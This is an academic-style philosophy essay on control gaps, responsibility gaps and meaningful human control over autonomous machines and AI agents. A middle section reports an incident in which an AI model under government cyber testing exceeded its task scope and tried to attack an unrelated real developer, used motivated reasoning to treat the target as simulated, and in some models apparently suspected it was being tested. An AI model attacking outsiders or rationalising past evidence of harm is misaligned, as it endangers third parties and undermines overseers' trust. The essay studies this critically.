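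Veluwenkamp and Hindriks generalise from the two drivers to say that an agent has a control gap exactly when it imposes more risk on others than is morally acceptable for that kind of agent. Where that limit lies is a separate question, but it may be stricter for machines, because people forgive some flaws as part of being human but may not forgive a similar but avoidable flaw in a machine. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks make this point in reply to Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, who objected that the account would allow any machine that makes fewer mistakes than humans.

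The fact that no one is to blame for an accident doesn't show that the risk was acceptable. If someone spikes a driver's drink and she sets off without noticing, she is not to blame for what follows, but she is as dangerous as a driver who chose to drink, and the risk to pedestrians is just as unacceptable. A sober driver's risk is acceptable because people accept the ordinary dangers of careful driving, which we can explain without mentioning blame.

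### Cases in which control and risk come apart

The claim that an agent has a control gap exactly when it imposes unacceptable risk would be false if an agent could have a gap without imposing such risk, or impose it without having a gap.

A toy robot that weighs about a kilogram might keep bumping into people's ankles because it cannot tell a person from a chair. It has very poor control over what it does, but it doesn't hurt anyone. It has no serious control gap, because such a light robot hardly needs to imitate moral control. If someone installs the same software in a forklift truck, the truck has a serious control gap. A control gap therefore depends on what the machine can do and who is nearby, as well as on how it makes decisions.

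Suppose the toy has a camera and films people in their bathrooms, but nobody ever watches the recordings. The toy injures no one, but an agent with moral control would leave the room. If "risk" meant only the risk of injury, the toy would have a control gap without imposing an unacceptable risk. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks can avoid this result because they also describe a control gap as raising the risk of wrongdoing, which includes more than injury.

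Definitions of a control gap are harder to apply to a capable machine with a bad goal. Suppose a farmer programs a drone to poison a rival's well. The drone copes with the wind, keeps clear of bystanders and delivers the poison exactly where he wants it. The risk is obviously unacceptable, but the drone has all the causal control it could need, including the power to turn back. Nothing in its software responds to the fact that poisoned water kills people, so more causal control would make it more dangerous. The drone has a control gap if the term is defined by comparing its behaviour with that of someone who has moral control, but not if it is defined by causal control alone.

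If the farmer hires a human poisoner instead, the claim fails. The poisoner is sober, understands that the family will die and could refuse. He has moral control, which is why he is to blame. He imposes an unacceptable risk without a control gap, because moral control is an ability and people can misuse their abilities. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks touch on this in a footnote asking whether a machine with full moral agency could have a weak will or a bad one, but they leave the question open.

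The claim is more plausible for minimal agents, since they imitate moral control only by behaving well. But then "control gap" covers both incompetence and bad goals, which need different remedies. Better sensors or training might fix the hospital robot, but the drone already does exactly what the farmer wants, so someone has to stop the farmer instead.

### Latent gaps

A control gap is latent until it leads to an accident or a mistake. The engineer who dropped the night-time pedestrian tests may have left a latent gap in every car her company sells. If most owners drive by day, the gap could stay latent for years.

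A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a machine has no control gap, especially if it has not yet encountered the situations it would handle badly. An accident is not proof of a gap either, as the example of the sober driver shows. To find out whether a machine has a gap, people have to examine its design and test it in situations it may encounter later.

### The duty of moral control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that there is a duty to prevent and close control gaps, which they call the duty of moral control. They reason that control gaps increase risk and tend to lead to accidents for which someone is to blame, so it is wrong to let them exist. Since they have already tied control gaps to unacceptable risk, anyone who accepts their account will find the duty hard to deny.

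Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe it as a second-order duty, meaning a duty to be in a position to fulfil other duties. A surgeon has a first-order duty not to injure her patient. She also has a second-order duty to be rested and sober when she begins to operate. If she turns up exhausted, she has already failed in the second-order duty, even if the operation goes well. They take the idea from the philosopher Robert Goodin, who argued that people with an obligation should make sure they can fulfil it.

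This doesn't quite fit machines. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks write that a machine with a control gap is prone to violate its own first-order obligations, but they hold that only moral agents can bear moral responsibilities. A self-driving car is only a minimal agent, so it has no obligation to stop for pedestrians. It would be better to say that people must make sure the car does what a moral agent in its place would be obliged to do. The first-order duty then belongs to those people, who must not expose pedestrians to unacceptable danger.

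Moral agents bear the duty for themselves, while a machine's enablers divide the duty for the machine among them. Designers, engineers and manufacturers are responsible for how the machine is built. Regulators are responsible for whether and where people may use it, and might, for example, require drones to keep a certain distance from built-up areas. Other public bodies shape the conditions in which machines operate, as local governments do with roads. A car may be safe on a motorway but have a control gap in a city centre, so the people who build it and the people who decide where it may drive need to know each other's assumptions.

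Enablers who fail in the duty are in principle directly to blame for the control gap, even while it is latent. If the gap then causes harm, they are also indirectly to blame for the harm. If one of the untested cars hits someone at noon for an unrelated reason, the engineer who dropped the night-time tests is still to blame for the gap, but not for the crash.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go further and say that a control gap in an artificial agent must be due to a failure by its enablers. This is true only if we judge the risk by what the enablers could have found out. If a car has a dangerous fault that no reasonable test would have revealed, it is odd to say the car has no control gap until somebody could have known about the fault.

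### Control gaps in organisations

An organisation has operators as well as enablers. The operators of a school include its teachers, who take part directly in what it does. Its enablers include the people who draw up the timetable and outsiders such as regulators.

An organisation can do something that none of the people making its decisions wants. Suppose three directors agree to open a factory if, for each of three conditions, a majority thinks it is met: the site is safe, the permits are in order and there is enough demand. Each director doubts a different condition. Every condition therefore gets two votes out of three, and the company opens the factory even though each director thinks that it shouldn't.

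Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give the example of an organisation whose management structure has not kept up with its rapid growth. Bad management may cause staff to make mistakes by leaving them short of supplies or under too much pressure. If the staff could do nothing about this, the managers are to blame, directly for the control gap and indirectly for the mistakes. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest that when enablers (here, the managers) are to blame and operators (the staff) are not, this is a sign of a control gap in the organisation, though not proof.

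Unlike a car, an organisation may be a moral agent. If it is, it bears the duty of moral control itself, alongside its enablers.

### The Claude Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well AI models could break into computer systems. One was Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which can work on long tasks without supervision.

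According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to attack a software developer who had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reported that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

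During the attack, the model described its target as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this mistake explained its behaviour. They recreated the situation just before the attack, using a simulator in place of the internet. The model was working from a summary of its earlier work, and the researchers added up to 16 clarifications to it, indicating that the target was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the target.

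With about four clarifications, the model answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it still prepared for or attempted an attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs.

One interpretation is that the model was receptive but not reactive, because it could recognise the moral reason not to attack but didn't act on it. The model needn't be a moral agent for this to be true, since it could be a minimal agent that imitates recognising moral reasons much better than it imitates acting on them.

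This interpretation is open to doubt, because the model may have recognised the reason only when someone asked. Between 11% and 57% of the runs in which models attacked contained any explicit written reasoning about harm, depending on the model. Under Fischer and Ravizza's theory, it also matters whether the same mechanism both recognises the reason and reacts to it. Answering a direct question and pursuing a long task may involve different mechanisms, in which case good answers would be weak evidence of how receptive the model is while it works. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly suggest that the model's training may have carried over better to answering questions than to long tasks.

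The researchers' main explanation is what they call motivated reasoning. When they asked whether the target was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking it wasn't. For example, it treated the target's use of AI coding tools as a sign of a simulation, although many real developers use them. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would let the model carry on with its task. If this explanation is right, the model's receptivity was at fault too, because its goal distorted its judgement of the facts. The researchers say their evidence about the cause is fairly indirect.

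The effect of the explicit instruction shows that the model could stop. It usually reacted to a ban, but not to evidence that it would harm a real person. This makes it hard to apply Fischer and Ravizza's claim that a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to all of them.

Mythos 5 has a control gap on any of these interpretations if we judge it by its behaviour. A person with enough moral control would have stopped on learning that the target was real. The replays were simulations, so they don't give a precise real-world rate, but the original incident happened on the real internet.

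Mythos 5 was not the only model whose answers and behaviour didn't match. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of seven models frequently attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, since the researchers found a clear mismatch in just three models when they asked only whether the target was real.

A separate set of 100 simulated scenarios may show a latent gap. Mythos 5 tried to complete an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. But the reasons GPT-5.5 wrote for holding back were mainly practical obstacles, rather than harm or the limits of its task. If those were its real reasons, it might attack when attacking is easier, and more causal control could make it more dangerous, as with the drone. Newer Anthropic models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they were also more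 likely to suspect they were being tested for this kind of behaviour, so their good results don't rule out a latent gap either.

AISI and Anthropic were both enablers, because AISI set the conditions of the test and Anthropic built the model. AISI explained that it gives models internet access and disables some safety filters in its tests to find out what the models can do before they reach the public. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes this and another incident to a failure of operational security and two problems with the model's alignment, one of them motivated reasoning. On Veluwenkamp and Hindriks' account, both organisations had a duty of moral control. No harm occurred, so no one can be indirectly to blame for any, but that doesn't settle whether either organisation failed in its duty.

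### Is a control gap just a product safety problem?

One could object that "control gap" is a new name for an old problem. Manufacturers already have a duty to test their products, look for dangers and fix faults. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks themselves say that control gaps in artificial agents are essentially due to faulty risk management.

For a self-driving car, the objection is largely right. An engineer who skips the night-time tests violates an ordinary safety duty. Telling her that the car has a control gap doesn't help her design a better test, and the definition doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

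The concept of a control gap applies to more than products, and it explains what a drunk driver, an overgrown company and a badly trained robot have in common. It also covers more than injury. A toy that films people in their bathrooms could pass every test for sharp edges and overheating and still fail to do what someone with moral control would do.

The biggest difference is what the designers have to anticipate. Engineers can list the ways a toaster might burn someone and guard against each one, but a machine that chooses its own methods may pursue a harmless goal in a harmful way that nobody anticipated. Mythos 5, for example, had the task of retrieving data from a simulated network and attacked a stranger, even though no part of the system had malfunctioned.

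Engineers can test for this kind of fault by changing a morally relevant fact and checking whether the machine's behaviour changes accordingly. Järviniemi and colleagues did this when they told the model that its target was real. A safety engineer could run the same kind of test on a self-driving car without using the term "control gap". She could put an empty cardboard box in the road, then a child-sized dummy, and check whether the car brakes harder for the dummy.

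## How control gaps and responsibility gaps relate

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks write that if an artificial agent has a control gap, its enablers must have failed in their duty, and also that if the enablers are to blame, the agent has a control gap. Together, these claims imply that a driverless car has a control gap exactly when its enablers are to blame. But careful engineers may build a car that fails to brake for a child-sized dummy, and a car that brakes perfectly may still kill someone through another person's fault.

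### Four versions of the crash

Small changes to the night-time crash produce four combinations of control gap and blame.

| | Someone is to blame | Nobody is to blame |
|---|---|---|
| The car has a control gap | An engineer skipped the night-time tests, and the car cannot recognise pedestrians in the dark | A new kind of street lamp blinds the car's cameras, and nobody could have known |
| The car has no control gap | A man pushes the pedestrian in front of the car | The pedestrian runs out from behind a van, too late for any brakes |

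The skipped tests fit Veluwenkamp and Hindriks' account best, because one person's carelessness explains both the danger and the blame. Blame is less clear when a control gap builds up from small failings. For example, the camera, prediction and braking teams might each accept a slight delay, and together the delays make the car stop too late. Each failing may be too slight to deserve much blame, which could make this a responsibility gap on the mismatch definition. But somebody usually had the job of checking how the parts worked together, and if nobody did, the people who organised the project are to blame for that.

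The street lamp is a harder case. The company tested its car under every kind of lamp in use. One afternoon, a city installs a new kind whose flicker is too fast for people to notice but makes the car's cameras miss pedestrians. That night the car hits a woman whom any sober driver would have seen. The car has a control gap by any ordinary standard, since it now does far worse than a careful person on streets where it drives every night. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say only that enablers are "in principle" to blame for a gap, which leaves room to excuse a failure, but these enablers did not fail at anything.

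Whether this case is also a responsibility gap depends on the definition. Da Silva includes self-driving cars that make errors their developers could not reasonably predict among the usual examples of responsibility gaps, and Matthias would certainly count this case as one. Himmelreich would too, because a human driver who hit a woman standing under a street lamp would be responsible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks' definition excludes it, because nobody deserves blame and so blame is not fitting.

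When both terms apply to the same crash, "responsibility gap" means that nobody can fairly be blamed for the death, while "control gap" describes the car, which is as dangerous after the crash as it was before. So even if nobody is to blame for the death, the company should take its cars off streets that have the new lamps, find the fault, and warn other manufacturers that use similar cameras. It also no longer has an excuse, so if it sends the cars out again unchanged and one of them kills somebody, the people who made that decision are to blame.

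The duty of moral control is more plausibly a duty to look for control gaps with reasonable care and to close those that turn up. It cannot simply be a duty to make sure there are no gaps, since nobody could have closed the one in this case in time. The duty also applies before the first death, when engineers who know that their tests will miss some faults can release cars gradually and investigate near misses.

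Nobody is to blame in the van example either. Someone who asks just about blame will therefore treat the two crashes alike, although only one of the cars is safe to send out tomorrow.

The man who pushes the pedestrian is no problem for Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's view, because he isn't an enabler. But suppose an engineer skips the night-time tests and the car happens to see perfectly well in the dark. The engineer is an enabler, and she is to blame for risking other people's lives, even though the car drives as well as a careful person would and has no control gap.

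Measuring risk by what the enablers had reason to believe would let both of Veluwenkamp and Hindriks' claims stand, since the untested car would then have a control gap and the car under the new lamps would not. But it would make the concept a poor guide to which cars belong on the road. It seems better to let a control gap depend on how the car would actually behave, and to give up the idea that control gaps and blame always occur together.

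### The employee who rarely makes mistakes

If a car can be safe overall while one of its enablers is at fault, a low accident rate does not settle who is to blame for a particular accident. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) make this objection to Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's account in *Responsibility Before Freedom*. They take the account to mean that once a machine's risk is below a tolerable limit, people can dismiss any harm it does as an accident. Their counterexample is an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than her colleagues. They argue that her good record does not reduce her responsibility for what she does wrong.

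Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that the standard for machines may be higher than for humans, but this doesn't answer the objection. However strict the limit is, a machine that meets it will occasionally hurt someone, and the objection is about whether meeting the limit is enough to show that nobody is to blame for that harm.

A better reply would be that whether the employee is to blame depends on how the particular harm came about, not on her record. If she steals from the till, she is to blame however good her record is. She is not to blame if she gives a customer the wrong medicine because the supplier mislabelled the box, even if her record is bad.

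A car cannot commit a moral wrong, so the same question has to be about its enablers. The company might have known that its very safe car misjudged one junction and left the fault alone, even though it could have fixed it for little money. If someone dies at that junction, the car's excellent record elsewhere does not excuse the company. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks can accept this, since their theory already makes blame depend on what people knew and whether they had an excuse. They might add that a risk the company could remove so cheaply was never acceptable. But then whether a risk is acceptable depends on what people could have done about it as well as on how many people it kills.

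Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke's own solution is to hold the user responsible. They argue that a machine has no right to act freely, so the user lends it her own right, along with the duty to respect other people's rights. The passenger who ordered the ride would then be responsible for the crash, which is hard to accept when she could not have discovered the fault. They themselves reject the idea that a person is responsible just because she knew something might go wrong, pointing out that a careful tourist isn't responsible for being mugged.

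### Does losing control remove responsibility?

Matthias thought that people lose responsibility for machines because they lose control over them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this connection and therefore propose "meaningful human control" as a way to keep people responsible.

The strength of the connection depends on how much control a person must have to be blamed. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, borrows a distinction from Himmelreich and Sebastian Köhler between strong control, which is full and direct, and weak control, which may be partial or indirect. Matthias's argument works only if blame requires strong control, and Khomkhunsorn argues that weak control is enough. Everyday cases support this view. A restaurant owner does not control the cook's every movement, but he is to blame if he hires a cook he knows to be careless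 about allergies and a customer dies as a result.

In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) go further and call the conditions of knowledge and control a red herring in this debate. They cite evidence from cognitive science that people have similar trouble knowing and controlling their own actions. If so, the problem posed by opaque, hard-to-control machines is not entirely new. One could also conclude, less comfortably, that people were never as responsible as they thought.

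The street lamp example also suggests that lost control does not explain every responsibility gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) separates a control condition for responsibility from a condition about what the person knew. The engineers had at least weak control, since they could have changed the software at any time before the crash, but they are excused because they did not know it needed changing.

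Matthias was also writing about people's control over the machine, whereas a control gap concerns the machine's control over its own conduct. A loss of human control therefore doesn't guarantee a control gap, though it may remove one way to prevent harm when there is a gap.

### Replacing the concept or splitting it

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose replacing responsibility gaps with control gaps. In a footnote, they explain that they reject responsibility gaps only in the sense of shortfalls in responsibility, and they allow that the term has other useful meanings.

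Veluwenkamp develops two concepts in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*. He reserves the name "epistemic responsibility gap" for the difficulty of identifying who is to blame. The other concept, "control misalignment", concerns control that is in the wrong place.

A crash can easily produce an epistemic gap. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) describe a car with a driver, a manufacturer, a supplier of digital systems and another company that supplies the machine learning. The car also learns from data that other drivers produce. One agency sets technical standards, another regulates traffic and a third licenses drivers. If one of them was careless, somebody is to blame, but a court may never find out who. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, which long predates machine learning. In *Uncovering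 the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) argues that the responsibility gap from new AI systems reduces to this problem and to questions about collective agency.

A control misalignment can exist even when everyone knows all the facts. For example, a car company might make a passenger responsible for stopping in an emergency but give her no brake, so that only the company has the control she needs to do her duty. A control misalignment also differs from a control gap, which is a shortfall in how one agent behaves. The car might drive so well that nobody ever needs the missing brake, but it would still be unfair to make the passenger responsible for emergency stops.

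The split is more useful than a simple replacement because the two gaps have different remedies. Investigators can narrow an epistemic gap by keeping better records of who decided what, but those records would not give the passenger a brake. The split still leaves out the family who know exactly what happened and agree that nobody deserves blame, but think someone owes them something.

### Kiener's argument that too many people are responsible

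Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), thinks that when an autonomous machine harms people, someone owes them something, and usually many people do. He understands responsibility as answerability. A person is answerable for an action if others can sensibly ask her to justify it by explaining her reasons and the good she saw in it. An eyewitness who can report the causes of a crash isn't answerable for it, because she has nothing to justify.

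Kiener then proposes that a person is answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if she caused it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. He calls this "strict moral answerability". It differs from strict liability in law, under which a person may have to pay or face punishment however careful she was. A strictly answerable person has to give an answer, but she can still escape blame by showing that she took proper care.

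His main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through sheer bad luck. Williams used the case to discuss the special regret of someone who has caused such a death. Kiener uses it to argue that the driver is responsible, in four steps:

1. The legal philosopher John Gardner held that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to do what it favours. It becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who has a reason to take the children to the beach today, but doesn't, has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise.
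2. The driver had an obligation to guard against hitting pedestrians, and he has hit one. So there is a next best thing for him to do.
3. He must not shrug the death off as bad luck that has nothing to do with him. That would show disrespect for the child and the parents, and so add a further harm to the death.
4. He avoids this by answering to the parents. They may demand that he acknowledge his part, explain what care he took and assure them that he meant no harm. If everyone already knows he was careful, he may only need to say that he did his best and failed for reasons beyond his control.

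Kiener concludes that strict answerability best explains what the driver owes, though he says his argument is not conclusive. Other philosophers disagree. David Shoemaker, for example, holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and a blameless accident does not reflect the driver's judgment.

Gardner's principle does not quite fit the case, because it concerns people who failed to do what they had reason to do, and the driver took all the care anyone could have asked of him. Kiener responds that what happened still did not match what the driver's precautions were for. It may be simpler to say that the driver had a reason not to kill the child as well as a reason to be careful, and acted only on the second. But the case against responsibility gaps assumes that no one has a reason to do the impossible. On that assumption, the driver had a reason not to kill the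 child only if he could have avoided the death at some earlier time, for instance by staying at home.

One could also accept that the driver owes the parents an answer without calling him responsible, since decency might require an answer from a babysitter who was holding the child's hand. But the babysitter didn't cause the death, and the parents would not ask her to acknowledge having killed their child. Kiener's account therefore explains a difference between the driver and the babysitter that general decency doesn't.

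Kiener then replaces the driver with an AI system. Many people now resemble the driver: the engineers who wrote the driving software, the team that tested it in unusual conditions, the officials who checked it against the standards, the designers who decided which alerts users would see, and the users. If each helped to cause the crash and had an obligation to guard against such crashes, each is strictly answerable. Kiener calls this responsibility abundance, and he says the real difficulty is dealing with so many answerable people.

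This is consistent with the view that nobody is to blame for the street lamp crash, because the engineers would be answerable to the woman's family without being blameworthy. But it weakens the connection between control and responsibility, because Kiener's two conditions don't require that anyone could have prevented the crash. A family might still find this abundance of answerable people disappointing. An answer from one driver who was there can mean a lot to them, but two hundred engineers could each truthfully reply that they did their part of the job properly.

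### The responsibility gaps that remain

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also think the debate has been too narrow. They distinguish four kinds of responsibility, each of which AI can undermine in a different way.

| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for wrongdoing because of intention, knowledge or control | An avoidable crash that no individual could predict or prevent |
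| Moral accountability | A duty to explain one's reasons and actions to other people | A doctor cannot explain an AI-assisted diagnosis to her patient |
| Public accountability | A duty of public agents to explain their actions to a public forum | A government relies on a private company's system that is hard to scrutinise |
| Active responsibility | A duty to promote shared goals and values | Engineers and managers look only at a system's technical benefits |

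The argument that responsibility gaps are incoherent is about blame, so at most it removes the culpability gap. Whether it does even that depends on how one describes the gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mainly worry that complicated and unpredictable systems give people new legitimate excuses. They fear that people who can expect to be excused will take less care, that victims will be less likely to receive compensation, and that the public may look for a scapegoat. All of this could happen even if every excuse were valid.

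The incoherence argument does not rule out an accountability gap as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe it. They describe a loss of people's ability to explain themselves to one another, and such a loss involves no contradiction. If people have reason to do only what they can do, a doctor who cannot explain her diagnosis has no duty to explain it, but she has still lost the ability to do so. She may also have had a duty, before she started using the system, to make sure she would be able to answer her patients' questions.

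The public accountability gap remains even if someone at the private company can explain the system, because citizens have no way to make them do it.

The active responsibility gap is closest to the worry about control gaps. It exists when people who design or use a system are not aware enough of their duties, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil them. One example is the engineer who skips the night-time tests because nobody at her company talks about pedestrians. Active responsibility gaps are therefore one cause of control gaps. Khomkhunsorn likewise denies that there is a culpability gap but thinks the accountability and active responsibility gaps are urgent. He emphasises a psychological cause, which is that people who rely on a machine may stop seeing its results as their own doing.

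Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that these distinctions may confuse matters, because people who suffer harm first want to know who is to blame. That may be true of many victims, but it doesn't follow that blame is all they need.

Andrew Rebera's *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* (2024) considers what else they may lack. Reactive attitudes are responses, such as resentment and gratitude, to how other people act and what they intend. People adjust these attitudes as they learn more, which Rebera argues is part of how they make sense of what happened to them. A widower may resent the driver who killed his wife, learn that the driver had a seizure, and gradually stop resenting him.

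AI agents can disrupt this process. The widower may not know whether it makes sense to resent a driverless car, or what he could learn about the car that would give him a reason to stop. Rebera calls this a hermeneutic harm, a harm to someone's ability to understand what has happened to them. It adds to the original harm, and it can occur whether or not responsibility gaps are real. So showing the widower that nobody deserves blame might not help him. An engineer who explained why the car failed to detect his wife might help more, though he may be looking for motives rather than causes.

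### Where people direct their blame

Blame can also fall on someone who had too little control over what happened. Madeleine Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person closest to an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

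The Tempe crash looks like an example. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020, they charged the operator in the driver's seat with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The NTSB spread the fault more widely. It gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also listed contributing factors. These included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, its poor oversight of its operators, its failure to deal with their tendency to stop paying attention, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

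The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so the operator was not simply a scapegoat. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for software teams, lists four things a person needs to have control: the authority to halt an action, access to the relevant information, the tools to change what is happening, and time to intervene. When people have lacked one of these, according to the guide, "responsibility has followed proximity rather than control". The operator had the authority to take over, a steering wheel and a brake, and she would probably have had time if she had been watching. But she could not put a second operator back in the car or reverse Uber's decision to switch off Volvo's emergency braking. Only Uber could do those things, and it faced no criminal charge.

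In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Niek Beckers and colleagues tested how people generally assign blame, which a single prosecution cannot show. They asked members of the public to divide responsibility for a crash among the driver, the vehicle and its manufacturer, in situations where automation had made it harder for the driver to take over in time. Participants blamed the driver most, even though they recognised that the driver was less able to avoid the crash.

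Ignorance of the driver's difficulty therefore can't fully explain the result. Participants may have blamed drivers for an earlier choice, such as relying on the system, much as people blame a drunk driver for getting into the car. That would be fair only if drivers knew how hard it would be to take over. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a 2025 interview study of 103 users of partly automated cars, which found that the cars often behaved unexpectedly and that users followed the operating rules inconsistently. Misplaced expectations would excuse some drivers, but not those who knowingly ignored the rules.

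Other experiments suggest that people do not always blame the nearest human. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* tested a version of Sparrow's autonomous weapon case on people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Participants were quite willing to hold the machine itself morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite work by Noh in which laypeople likewise spread responsibility across networks of humans and AI systems.

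One difference between partly automated cars and autonomous weapons may explain some of this. The car still has a driver in the seat whose official job is to take over, whereas an autonomous weapon chooses its own target. A driverless car is more like the weapon. If people treat it similarly, they may blame the car and blame its makers too little, which would be a mistake whenever an engineer skipped the tests.

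## A machine's control of itself and people's capacity to steer it

A control gap concerns a machine's control over its own conduct, and it can exist whether or not anyone could stop the machine. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks open their paper with nightmares about machines and organisations that are out of control, such as the killer cyborg in *The Terminator*. People who share this fear usually mean instead that nobody could stop the machine.

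The two kinds of control often go together, because one way to make a machine safer is to let someone intervene, but one can exist without the other.

| | People can steer it | Nobody can steer it |
|---|---|---|
| Its risk is acceptable | A slow airport shuttle that keeps clear of people and that staff can stop or reroute | A fleet of cars that drive better than people do but that nobody can stop, reroute or update |
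| Its risk is unacceptable | A car that instantly obeys every spoken order, including an order to stop in the middle of a motorway | A car that cannot recognise pedestrians in the dark and has no brake pedal, stop button or radio link |

In *A new control problem*, Nyholm (2022) shows that more human control can make a machine less safe, using the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's example of a car that obeys every order. The car may cause a pile-up because its passenger has more power over it than she would over an ordinary driverless taxi.

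The safe fleet that nobody can steer is the most important case for the theory of control gaps. Suppose these cars kill a tenth as many people as human drivers did. The residents of one street then vote to close it to traffic so their children can play there, but the cars keep coming. They drive slowly and never hit anyone, yet the children can't use the street. If acceptable risk is all that matters, nothing is wrong with the cars.

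Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could reply that the cars do have a control gap, because their account covers wrongdoing as well as injury, and a person with moral control would respect the vote. On this view, a car without a control gap obeys legitimate decisions, so people can steer it. But they can steer it only as long as its software correctly recognises their decision as legitimate. If it doesn't, they have no other way to control the car, such as a brake that still works when the machine behaves badly.

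The fleet's safety also depends on the world staying much as it is. If new street lamps blind these cars' cameras too, nobody can repair the software or take the cars off the road. Safety is therefore one reason to want people to be able to steer even a machine that is safe today. Whether there are other reasons depends partly on what kind of human control is worth having.

### Meaningful human control

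According to Wood (2026), the phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Richard Moyes of Article 36, a campaign group that urged the British government to regulate autonomous weapons in 2013. The group did not explain in detail what such control required, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to develop a theory of it.

They start from the premise that having a human "in the loop" is not enough. Someone whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but she may have no idea whether she ought to press it. They then adapt Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control by treating the machine as part of the process through which people decide and act. This gives them two conditions that a system must meet.

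The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, so that its behaviour would be different if those reasons were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow this idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if, among other things, she would not believe it if it were false. They illustrate it with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. The classifier did very well, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf, so it was not tracking the difference between the animals.

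A machine has to track both the facts around it and people's moral reasons. For example, a weapon must both detect children near the target and hold its fire because of them.

The reasons that count can belong to people other than the machine's user. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a driverless car should follow the traffic rules that public authorities set and some unwritten conventions of the road, but perhaps not one driver's peculiar interpretation of them. A car that refuses its passenger's request to speed can therefore be under meaningful human control.

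The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using a machine to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and how it might affect the world. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably react to her because of what the machine does.

Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business. The commanders accept responsibility for how they use it but overestimate what it can do. Everyone means well, but nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use, as the condition requires, so the weapon is not under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven care about this partly because a person who understands a machine and expects to answer for it is more likely to prevent harm.

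A machine can meet both conditions and still be harmful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and deliberately uses it for an unlawful attack. They think the weapon meets both conditions, since it does what the commander wants and she understands what it is doing. By the same reasoning, the farmer who sends a drone to poison his rival's well has meaningful human control over it, although the drone poses an unacceptable risk.

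### Near and distant reasons

People usually have several reasons for doing even a simple thing, and a machine may track some of them and miss others. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give the example of a car steering right. The driver may want it to steer right so that she can leave the motorway. She wants to leave the motorway to go home, and to go home so that she can get to bed early and do her job well the next day. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call reasons close to the action "proximal" and more remote ones "distal". This section calls them "near" and "distant".

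A car can respond perfectly to near reasons, braking and merging whenever it should, without tracking the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, think this problem is worse for AI agents that carry out long series of actions autonomously. They imagine an agent that handles email for the leader of a research group. Over a week it declines several meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a scheduling conflict. Most of the refusals go to students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The group leader cares a great deal about supervising her students, so she would reject this pattern even though she could have defended each refusal.

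She cannot solve the problem by approving each email herself, because then she would hardly need the agent. Baum and colleagues want her to set out her commitments before the agent starts. They describe this as a way to close a control gap, by which they mean keeping the agent's risk acceptable. Their example seems to involve more than risk, though. A few missed meetings may do no serious harm, yet the agent is running part of her research group in a way she would not have chosen.

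### Whose reasons count

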